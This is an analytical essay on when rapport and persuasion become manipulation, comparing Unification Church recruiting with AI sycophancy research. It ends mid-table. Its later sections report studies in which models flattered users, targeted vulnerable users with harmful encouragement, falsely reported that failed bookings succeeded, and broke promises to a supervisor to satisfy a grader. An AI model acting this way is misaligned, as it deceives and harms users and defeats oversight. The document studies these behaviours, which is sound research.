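Defenders of the idea of mind control made much the same reply and added that 4 percent was impressive. A revival preacher may bring a smaller share of a stadium to the altar, and those people go back to their jobs, whereas the church's converts gave up their careers to work for it full time. The comparison somewhat overstates the workshops' effect, because the guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church, and nearly everyone its members approached on the street had refused. Still, the workshops had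 a large effect on a few lives, since hardly any of those 40 people would have become full-time members without them.

Defenders of this reply accept that a method can be manipulative even if it fails with 96 people in 100, so they can no longer infer manipulation from the method's power. They have to point to something else, such as the withheld information.

A high success rate is not a good sign of manipulation either. A doctor who shows patients an X-ray of a broken arm will quickly convince almost all of them that the arm is broken, largely regardless of their personalities and even if they badly wanted to hear otherwise. The doctor hasn't manipulated any of them. An assistant might likewise persuade nearly every user by pointing out that the lunch plan leaves out delivery costs.

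### How far conversational models move people

Researchers can measure influence more cleanly with assistants than Barker could with workshops, because they can randomly assign who talks to a model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious dietary supplements. About a third then read cards with arguments favoring one side. The others had at least five exchanges with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had the goal of arguing for one side and did not disclose it. In some conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the rest,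 they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

The table shows the percentage of people who switched to the side that the cards or the model favored, out of those who started on the other side. The percentages come from Akbulut and colleagues' published participant counts.

| | Slanted cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
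| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In three of these six groups, the model won over most of the people it was meant to persuade. This does not show that it was irresistible. The funds and supplements did not exist, so participants had no experience to weigh against the model's arguments. Someone who moved from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale also counted as having changed sides. The cards changed many minds without any conversation. The model instructed to manipulate won over a larger share of people than the cards did, by about 30 percentage points in finance, 18 in public policy and 9 in health.

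The effects were smaller when participants thought their own money was at stake. In finance, 62 percent of those who had talked to the manipulative version put bonus money into their chosen strategy, compared with 52 percent of those who had read the cards. In public policy, 15 percent gave part of their bonus to a campaign group, compared with 12 percent, and in health the gap was about one percentage point. Only the finance result was statistically significant. Indian participants' results also differed from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. Influence that varies this much with the person and the topic does not fit the textbook's description of brainwashing.

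Akbulut and colleagues also counted the manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8 percent when it was not, yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. In conversations about health, the version instructed to manipulate changed more minds. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while disparaging an out-group or casting doubt on other sources of information correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory, and they depend on a second language model that identified the tactics. It was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent of the time on a set of hard ones.

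Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish the harm of a manipulative attempt from the harm of its consequences, which they measure separately. They hold that the attempt wrongs a person by undermining their reasoning, even if it fails. The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on consequences. It bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A developer testing a model before release has not yet seen such harm and can observe only how the model behaves.

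The researchers did not include flattery among the eight tactics they counted, and they left companionship and romance for future work. Their results show that a model can sway people in a short conversation about an unfamiliar choice, but reveal little about the effects of a month of friendly conversations.

### Strong influence by good reasons

Some of the largest effects come from conversations that give people facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which a model talked with people about conspiracy theories they believed. When the model supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being instructed to persuade, belief fell by an average of 11.6 points, a little over half a standard deviation. When the researchers warned participants that the model would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than in the standard version. Only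 a model told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. Akbulut and colleagues cite two experiments from 2025 with similar results. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual material in a model's replies mattered more than personalization or the size of the model, and Lin and colleagues found that models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

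Models can also be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports this result from four experiments in which participants talked by text with either a model or a human persuader, without knowing which. But an expert may persuade few people, so a model that does better is not necessarily hard to resist. The result also doesn't show that the model argued unfairly, since it might have recalled more relevant facts.

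Success can also mean different things within one experiment. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The versions that most improved people's opinion of the petition did not reliably collect the most signatures. How much people learned was closely related to how much their opinion changed, but not to whether they signed. The signatures may have come from pressure, or many people may have already agreed with the petition and needed only a prompt to act.

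*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) gives the clearest reason not to measure manipulation by its success. In its advertising experiment, about 61 percent of participants chose a sponsored product when a model promoted such products without restriction. The share was 55.5 percent when the products were labeled as sponsored and participants were warned that some would be promoted, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 40.7 percent when the researchers told the model to hide its intent to persuade. Ranking the three conditions by success would therefore make the one with hidden intent seem the least manipulative.

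### A small rate among very many users

A weak effect can still do great harm if it reaches enough people. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an assistant has 500 million users and that each year a million of them show it a plan to quit a job, as the woman with the lunch business did. If 10 percent would resign after an honest reply and 12 percent after a flattering one, flattery would cause 20,000 extra resignations a year. The church needed about 1,000 workshop guests, and a great deal of its members' time, to gain 40 lasting recruits.

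An experiment could easily miss an effect of this size. With 1,000 people in each group, a true difference between 10 and 12 percent would fail to reach statistical significance about 70 percent of the time. Akbulut and colleagues observed a slightly larger gap in donations, between 12 and 15 percent, and with roughly 1,200 people in each group it was not significant either. A developer who detects no effect in a trial of that size therefore cannot assume that the effect on all its users is negligible.

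But the same multiplication applies to good advice. If the assistant had been flattering its users and its developer corrected this, 20,000 people a year would keep jobs they would otherwise have left. Multiplying a rate by the number of users shows how much is at stake, but not whether the influence was manipulative.

A success rate, high or low, cannot identify manipulation by itself. It becomes useful when researchers vary one part of a message and keep the rest the same. *Just the Facts* found that removing the evidence removed much of the effect, which suggests that the evidence was what persuaded people. A researcher could test the lunch plan in the same way by giving every user identical advice, adding praise for half of them, and comparing how many in each group resign. If the praise led more people to resign, something other than a good reason would have moved them. The researcher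 would still have to check that the plan did not deserve the praise, and that the users had not already decided to resign and come only for encouragement.

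## Concealment as a test

Under the concealment test, rapport is manipulative if it works only while the person does not know who is behind it or what it is for. A swindler's letter about an inheritance similarly stops working on anyone who learns the truth. Applying the test means establishing what the person didn't know and asking what they would have done if they had known it, without having to show that the influence was irresistible.

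### Recruitment in the San Francisco Bay Area

The Unification Church's recruiters around San Francisco often did not say whom they represented. The New York Review of Books describes a recruit named Chris who went to the church's farm at Boonville, a few hours north of the city, and signed up for another week and then three more. He wrote that he had found "the warmth and free acceptance for which I had been searching". In all that time nobody told him that the farm belonged to the church. Dahl and Kaller, in *The Road Not Taken*, heard similar stories from former members who had met recruiters in Boston, San Francisco and elsewhere. All of them said the church had recruited them under false pretenses.

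Former members who tell their stories to reporters are not a random sample. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter, whose American workshop figures nearly matched Barker's, spoke to people still in the church. From the accounts of members in different parts of the country, he concluded that about half of those who joined in the early 1970s had been recruited through deception. He called the process generally surreptitious in the Bay Area, a major source of recruits. His figure is an estimate, but members had little reason to exaggerate their own group's dishonesty.

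It also implies that about half of the new members joined without being deceived in this way. Galanti knew who ran Camp K before she arrived, and the affection still influenced her. Concealment brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away, but warmth could also influence people without it.

### The lawsuit by Molko and Leal

Two former members who sued the church left the most detailed account of how the concealment worked. According to the Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), two recruiters approached David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979. They said they lived in an "international community" of socially conscious people and invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. After dinner they showed slides of the farm and urged him to board a van that was leaving in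 a few minutes. When he asked again on his second full day at Boonville, a member, Bethie Rubenstein, said the group was the Creative Community Project and had no link to any religious organization. The next day she named Moon, along with Aristotle and Jefferson, as a source of the group's teachings, but did not mention that he led it.

Molko learned who the recruiters were on his twelfth day. Members explained that people who had heard bad things about the church tended not to listen if they knew from the start who was talking. He was angry and confused, but he stayed, gave the church $6,000 and became a member.

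Tracy Leal was 19 when recruiters met her that June as she changed buses. She said she did not want to get involved with a religious group, and they replied only that their members "all came from different religious backgrounds." On her second day at Boonville, a director of the camp denied that they were Moonies. The recruiters told her the truth after 22 days, and she stayed too. Both left only after deprogrammers hired by their parents seized them on the street.

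The result of the concealment test depends on its timing. At the bus stop the result is clear, because Leal had told the recruiters what would make her refuse. Three weeks later the truth no longer made her leave. If a friendship only had to survive disclosure, recruiters could pass the test by waiting long enough, which is roughly what they did. The test has to apply to the first decision that the hidden fact would have changed, in this case whether to get into the van.

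Molko and Leal sued for fraud and for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Leal also claimed false imprisonment, and Molko wanted his $6,000 back. The lower courts had ruled for the church without a trial. To prove fraud, a plaintiff must show that the defendant knowingly misrepresented or hid a fact to make the plaintiff rely on it, that the plaintiff justifiably relied on it, and that harm resulted. For the appeal, the church conceded that its members had lied about its identity to recruit the two. It argued that the later disclosure had "cured" the lie, since both knew the truth when they formally joined. Molko and Leal answered that by then the church's methods had left them unable to decide against joining.

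Six of the seven justices held that the fraud claims could go to trial. They reasoned that the U.S. Constitution protects religious belief absolutely but does not protect every act based on belief, and that this suit challenged the church's practice of hiding its identity rather than its teachings. The church could still preach, worship and recruit openly, so liability would be only a marginal burden. The justices also considered a proposal to require religious groups to get informed consent before trying to convert anyone, and found that this would burden religion more than liability for fraud. The claims for emotional distress and for the $6,000 survived because they rested on the same alleged deception. The false imprisonment claim failed because Leal admitted that she had been physically free to go and said that she had stayed for fear that her family would be damned, and threats of divine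 punishment are protected speech.

The majority held only that a jury might find that the church had brainwashed Molko and Leal. Justice Carl Anderson, dissenting, thought both had kept their judgment throughout. Molko had threatened to hit a member who was following him, doubted that Moon was the Messiah, and kept several thousand dollars that he never mentioned to the church. Anderson thought they stayed largely because of the people they had met. Molko found Rubenstein and another member "fascinating, intelligent -- a joy to be with", and Leal said that "large doses of attention and listening and care" had kept her at Boonville.

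Barker argued that deceptive recruitment should be kept apart from brainwashing, because victims of mind control cannot decide for themselves whether to join, while deceived people can decide but do so on false information. On this view, the recruiters could have wronged Molko and Leal at the bus stop even if neither ever lost the capacity to choose. The plaintiffs needed to argue brainwashing to connect an early lie to a membership that began after they knew the truth. Friendship explains the connection more simply. By the twelfth day, leaving meant giving up people Molko had grown fond of, and he had met them only because they lied to him. Anderson's evidence fits this explanation well, although he used it to argue that the two had chosen freely.

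### Hidden influence and the open guilt trip

Some philosophers make concealment part of the definition of manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They reason that people who know about an attempt to influence them can weigh it or resist it like anything else that bears on the decision, while people who don't know carry out someone else's plan believing it is their own.

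They illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If friends parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him without manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing. If other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is sure to find them, they do manipulate him, even though he already agrees that he should drink less. This verdict is stricter than the definition of manipulative rapport, under which the friends with the articles would not be manipulating him because they serve an end he has accepted. Galanti's case is also awkward, because she hid her identity and purpose from Jane while the two grew friendly but was not trying to steer Jane toward anything.

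Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be completely open. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father does not want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, a man wants a promotion that his colleague, a recovering alcoholic, also wants, so he openly tempts the colleague to drink. A companion app that answers a goodbye by telling the user how lonely it will be is just as open.

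Susser and his co-authors reply that the father coerced his daughter if she could not resist the guilt, and that she simply acted on a bad reason if she could. But this leaves out a peculiar feature of guilt trips, which is that the father makes refusing him unpleasant without giving her any information about New York. Pressure accounts of manipulation place this between persuasion and coercion. Such pressure has a moderate effect on people in general. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combined 47 results and found an average correlation of 0.26 between guilt and doing what someone asks.

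Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would stop being a manipulator the moment the customer saw through him, although he had done nothing differently. Victims would share the blame for not being alert enough, and governments might educate the public when they should restrain the salesmen. One could avoid this by requiring only an attempt to hide the influence. That version suits the testing of assistants, because a tester can look for such attempts without waiting to see who notices, but it still doesn't cover the case of the father.

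The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can specify how much those who influence others must reveal. He asks whether a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and his co-authors answer that people don't need to understand every mechanism, as long as their ordinary assumptions about an influence are roughly right. Smokers can guess why the warnings are there. The woman with the lunch plan presumably assumes that an assistant calls a plan brilliant because it is good. If preference training has taught the assistant to praise most plans, her assumption is wrong, even though nobody has lied to her.

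### Flattery that people see through

Flattery would be a good case for the concealment test if it needed a listener who takes it at face value, but research only partly supports that idea. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis, pooled 69 studies of how people try to make others like them. Ingratiation slightly improved people's performance ratings and had a clearly stronger effect on how much others liked them. Both effects were weaker when the motive was obvious. Some of that difference may come from skill, because people who flatter transparently may also flatter badly.

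An experiment can rule out skill by keeping the compliments the same and changing only what people know about them. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a game in which a computer asked yes-or-no questions to guess the animal they had in mind. Some players received praise they had reason to think was sincere, others received praise after being told it had nothing to do with their work, and the rest got neutral feedback. Nass later wrote in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that people liked the flattering computer as much as the accurate one. Praise also made them think they had done better, whether it seemed sincere or random.

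With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could detect only a large difference between sincere and random praise, so it cannot show that the two work equally well. It does show that praise can please people who know it is empty. But these players had no reason to suspect that the computer wanted anything from them, whereas someone who notices a recruiter's motive has reason to be on guard.

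People may be swayed by flattery even when its motive is obvious. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* opens by congratulating readers on their exceptional judgment and offering them a subscription for $9.99 a month. Most readers will roll their eyes at this, but the article maintains that even obviously manipulative compliments are remarkably effective. This is compatible with Gordon's result if people think less of a flatterer they have seen through but keep some of the good feeling from the compliment.

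### Whether users notice, and whether warnings help

Some users notice when an assistant flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzes Reddit discussions of how people detect sycophancy in ChatGPT, what they do to reduce it and why they think it happens. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so we cannot tell from their posts how many others missed it. Other research did little to answer that question at the end of 2025. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how sycophancy is measured and concluded that researchers do not evaluate how people perceive it.

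Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warning labels help users. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. They always instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Only the banner above the chat varied, and a quarter of the participants saw none. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they meant to apologize or otherwise make amends. The table gives the effect of each banner compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

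| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Wish to use it again | Belief in being right | Intention to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is AI, not human | less than 0.08 either way | less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It is AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning of harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

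Telling people that they were talking to an AI, the focus of recent legislative proposals, had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot somewhat less and find it less objective. Those changes were statistically significant, but the changes in the last two columns were not. People warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong were about as sure that they had been right as people who had read nothing, and felt just as understood and cared for.

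Ibrahim and colleagues' title is slightly too strong. Their results do not rule out that the explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations, and the team had decided beforehand that a reduction of 0.15 would matter. A reduction of 0.2 would probably still leave most of the influence in place, since live conversations with a sycophantic model raised the same rating by about one point out of seven in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not stop sycophantic models from making people overconfident in political discussions.

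However, none of the banners disclosed that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take users' side and to keep those instructions secret. They warned instead that the chatbot *may* agree with users. Participants learned about the instructions only after they had answered the questions. The experiment therefore tested a general warning, and a banner that read "We have told this chatbot to take your side" might have had a larger effect.

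Whether a more specific disclosure would help depends on why the warnings failed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that others fall for flattery but doubt that they do themselves. If so, a more specific disclosure should help. They also suggest that sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood, which the warnings didn't change. In that case, a specific disclosure might fail too, much as Jane's compliment worked on Galanti even though she knew about love bombing. Chan and Sengupta's 2010 study, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that flattery still influences people's behavior even when they recognize it as insincere.

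### What disclosure can and cannot establish

A user can't correct for an assistant's flattery without knowing how much it flatters. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. Replies chosen to fit what a person already believes are not a fair sample of the evidence, and someone who mistakes them for one becomes too confident. For example, suppose that half of all business plans are good, and that an honest adviser praises 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. The adviser's praise raises the chance that a plan is good from 50 to 80 percent. If an assistant praises 95 percent of good plans and 90 percent of bad ones, its praise raises the chance only to about 51 percent. The woman with the lunch plan cannot tell from a single compliment which kind of adviser she has, and a banner that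 says "may agree with you" does not tell her how often the assistant praises bad plans.

Influence that remains after full disclosure may still be dishonest. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the model would try to persuade them barely reduced the effect of its evidence, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings also barely reduced the effect of unearned agreement. Both good reasons and flattery can still influence people after a warning, so continued influence does not distinguish between them.

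Influence that ends when the truth comes out is more suspicious, but this isn't proof either. People sometimes reject sound advice because they dislike whoever gave it, and the church's members justified their lies by saying that bad publicity kept people from giving them a fair hearing. That doesn't excuse lying to Leal, who had asked about the one thing that mattered to her. It would be a better excuse for a recruiter who gave a stranger good directions to the bus station without mentioning the church.

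Disclosure is most useful for identifying lies and hidden instructions, since an auditor can check for these without judging anyone's feelings. If a company has told its assistant to promote a sponsor's products or take the user's side, an auditor can compare those instructions with what users could learn. Flattery that comes from preference training is harder to catch this way because there may be no instruction to find, and a fraud claim like Molko's requires someone who knew the truth and hid it. But once a developer has measured how often its assistant praises bad plans, it knows something that would change how users read the praise, and its own disclosure rules could require it to tell them.

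## The purpose behind the affection

By the time Galanti visited, the church's San Francisco center had stopped hiding its name. Someone asked her at the door whether she understood that this was the Unification Church, and she signed a release form naming it before she left for Camp K. Her hosts would have done better on a concealment test than the people who recruited Molko. She thought this honesty had lowered her guard. The purpose of the affection bothered her, because she believed her hosts' wish to recruit her shaped how they treated her.

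In its simplest form, the purpose test counts warmth as manipulative if someone gives it as a means to something else. Whoever applies the test has to find out why a person was kind, which is harder than checking whether they told the truth.

### Lofland's five stages

The sociologist John Lofland saw the church's recruiting turn into a procedure. In the early 1960s he lived with the missionary Young Oon Kim and a small group of American members. Most of their recruiting efforts failed, and Lofland later called them "weak, haphazard, and bumbling". Most people who joined did so because of a personal tie to a member, often a relative. He returned to the movement about a decade later and, in *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977), described the techniques it had developed since. He divided them into picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing.

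Molko's and Galanti's experiences illustrate the stages. Picking up means approaching a stranger, such as Molko at his bus stop, and offering an invitation. Hooking takes place over dinner and a first talk, where attentive hosts try to get the guest to agree to a longer stay. Molko saw slides of the farm while a van waited. Encapsulating means moving the guest to a place where members fill the day and supply nearly all the conversation. Loving is the love bombing that follows, such as Jane's compliment. Committing means drawing the guest by small steps into longer stays, work for the group and finally membership.

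This sequence is evidence of purpose that doesn't depend on knowing anyone's private thoughts. In the early 1960s, members mostly converted people they already cared about. By the 1970s they were choosing strangers to recruit and then becoming affectionate toward them, and each stage prepared the guest for the next request. The sequence is better evidence about the organization than about any one member's feelings, and it doesn't show that the method was effective. Lofland thought the church might prove to have built one of the most effective conversion organizations ever, but that is hard to reconcile with Barker's counts.

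The stages apply poorly to assistants. Lofland was cautious about generalizing even his earlier account of conversion. Breschel notes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* that he offered it only as an example of how to model one movement. Users usually start the conversation with an assistant, so the "picking up" stage is unnecessary. Du and colleagues add that human flatterers often steer a conversation toward a chance to give praise, while language models mostly wait for the user to state an opinion or a feeling and then endorse it.

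### What Galanti found in place of brainwashing

Galanti monitored herself throughout the weekend for signs of brainwashing. She concluded that she had been looking for the wrong thing because she was thinking in terms of brainwashing. She had experienced socialization, the process by which every child learns a culture, and it had affected her feelings first. A guest who enjoys the company stays a little longer and gradually comes to think like the people around her.

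Some of the techniques, unlike Jane's compliment, were too transparent to affect her. Her cover story was that she taught third grade, and John, the member assigned to her as a "spiritual father", replied that he had been a schoolteacher too. He also said she reminded him of a close friend, and someone else said she resembled a sister-in-law.

She compared the camp with a summer of fieldwork in a Guatemalan village. After a month there, she could not remember her husband's voice. She also did not buy more of the local weavings because $30 seemed expensive, although similar ones would have cost over $100 at home. The village had changed her sense of what was normal without anyone trying to. If she was right that the camp worked in much the same way, the influence alone cannot explain why the camp seems more troubling, and the difference is that people there wanted something from her.

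A friend who had once belonged to the church picked Galanti up afterwards, and Galanti asked the friend to remind her what was so bad about the Moonies. The next day, she interviewed a former deprogrammer and asked what she did with her clients. The woman said she had been doing it to Galanti since the interview began. Galanti hadn't noticed because she didn't think she needed deprogramming.

### Recruiters who meant it

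Many recruiters probably did care about the people they recruited. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins suggests that members' affection could express their belief that being close to divine love let them radiate love and so win others to the truth. A member who believed this would see no conflict between loving newcomers and converting them. Galanti described the members as both victims and victimizers.

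Jane's affection fails the simple purpose test because it served to recruit Galanti, but so does much ordinary kindness. A salesperson is friendly in order to sell. A therapist is warm partly because patients speak more freely to someone they trust, and Robbins points out that sociologists have described psychotherapy as persuasion and even as thought reform. A friend may cook someone dinner hoping to end a quarrel.

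As the definition of manipulative rapport implies, it is more useful to ask whether the other person has accepted the purpose of the affection. The therapist's patient came to get better, but the salesperson's customer may have come for a small car and gone home with a large one because it felt rude to disappoint someone so pleasant. Galanti had agreed to a weekend of lectures and volleyball, but not to let anyone save her soul. If affection rather than argument had led her to join, that affection would have been manipulative even if Jane was entirely sincere. Jane's sincerity affects how much we should blame her, but it can't settle whether she manipulated Galanti, just as parents' love for their children can't settle whether they were right to hire kidnappers.

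Another clue is whether the affection lasts after someone declines to join. A friend who invites someone to church and hears "no" usually remains a friend. If a recruiter's affection ends at that point, it was probably meant for recruiting. This clue can mislead, because a sincere recruiter may not have time to keep up with people who decline, and a patient one may stay friendly and try again later.

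### Substitutes for intent

No one can rely on an assistant's answer when they ask it in private what it really wanted. Users also lack some of the context that helps a salesperson's customer judge flattery. Du and colleagues observe that people in familiar roles know roughly how to interpret each other's flattery, while an assistant may be an expert, a collaborator and a confidant within one conversation.

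The problem is pressing because the European Union's AI Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use intent to separate such techniques from incidental manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes looking for intent outside the model, in what its designers wanted, what the product is for or what the user wanted. It also suggests asking what effect someone could have foreseen, as courts do in negligence cases. These tests can give different answers. The designers of the assistant that praises the lunch plan may have wanted honest advice, while the product exists to keep subscribers, an incentive that is even stronger for companion apps. Foreseeable harm is the easiest to establish, but a developer can foresee a harm without wanting it.

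*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides the problem into four elements. The table applies them to the lunch plan.

| Element | Meaning | The lunch plan | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person raises the system's reward in training | Praise pleases her, so she gives the reply a thumbs-up | A system may not act on its incentives |
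| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behavior serves an objective | The assistant praises the plan because it expects approval | Researchers have no agreed measure |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her | She takes the praise for a judgment of the plan | It is unclear how much she must know |
| Harm | She would have been better off without the influence | She resigns and runs out of money | Someone must decide what counts as better off |

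Carroll and colleagues think that leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation makes it too broad, because a system trying out replies at random could then manipulate someone by accident. They therefore want to know whether the behavior is part of a systematic pattern. One proposal they discuss is to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts. If an assistant found new ways to influence a user whenever the old ones stopped working, its influence would look planned.

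On Klenk's account, manipulation requires only carelessness about whether an influence shows people real reasons, not a plan. Carroll and colleagues cite a similar view from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who requires an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it, but no awareness of manipulating anyone. Both accounts fit a salesperson who would use facts or flattery, whichever sold more cars. To apply them to an assistant, we have to look at how training selected its replies. If training favored praise because users liked it, and would have done so whether or not the praise helped them understand their situation, it was careless in Klenk's sense. We still have to say whose aim this was, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

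Du and colleagues, who are communication researchers, distinguish empathy from sycophancy by its aim. They describe empathy as taking another person's perspective and responding to their feelings in order to understand them. Sycophancy can echo the same feelings, but its aim is to please, and it serves the flatterer. Since Du and colleagues deny that AI systems have aims or self-interest, applying this contrast to an assistant requires some substitute for intent. But perspective-taking still shows in a reply. The warm, accurate answer to the lunch plan addresses what would happen to a newcomer who gave up her income, whereas the flattering one responds only to her excitement.

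### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

Of Carroll and colleagues' four elements, incentive is the easiest for a developer to examine, because the developer chose what to reward. The developer can draw the system's decision, the relevant facts about the world and the reward as points joined by arrows. If a path runs from the decision through the user's mood to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence it. In the lunch-plan conversation, praise raises the user's confidence, which makes a thumbs-up more likely, and the thumbs-up raises the reward. That path would disappear if an accountant who never saw her reaction graded the replies instead.

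According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

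OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed delusional statements. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

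Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and none of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user tests looked good.

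This account suggests carelessness more than a plan to flatter. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and nobody in the account asks for more of it. But the company did want users to like the replies. It gave their approval more influence in training, then used their approval to judge the result. The thumbs signal is a likely cause of the sycophancy, but the account doesn't prove it, because it is OpenAI's own early assessment of several changes made at once and doesn't compare models trained with and without that signal.

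In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. "Disingenuous" normally describes someone who hides what they think, but OpenAI's explanation requires only a reward that rose when users felt supported, not any hidden thoughts.

### Training on simulated users

Less than six months before that release, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such a reward could teach a small model to manipulate and deceive users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded replies that encouraged it. In another, the assistant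 tried to book a trip and failed, but the user could not see the failure. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated users responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A generally overfriendly model would not single out users this way. The pattern looks purposeful, although a reward for pleasing each user is enough to explain it. Standard sycophancy tests did not detect this behavior, because the trained model scored about the same as the original.

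Attempts to correct the behavior sometimes made it harder to notice. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Adding ordinary safety data improved the assistant's scores on standard tests but did not make the therapy conversations much safer.

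Williams and colleagues also asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while proposing to deceive the user for their own good. In this it closely resembles a sincere recruiter, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its answer. The researchers suspect that training distorted the reasoning to justify whatever had earned a reward. If so, good intentions stated in a model's reasoning are weak evidence that it meant well.

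The researchers simulated the users and admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The models were also small by current standards, though the effect appeared in versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment showed that this kind of reward can produce targeted manipulation. It did not measure how often training on real users does so, and GPT-4o is only one case.

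### What a model believes its grader wants

Rewards may teach a model useful behavior for the wrong reason. A model that gives honest advice during training may be following its developers' wishes, or it may have learned that the automated grader that scores its replies rewards honesty. The model behaves the same way in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these explanations by changing what a model believed. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The team trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and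 news articles, which described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. A second copy was trained on documents that reversed the two preferences. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognize such a statement as a test and choose the users' side because they expect graders to reward it.

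Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
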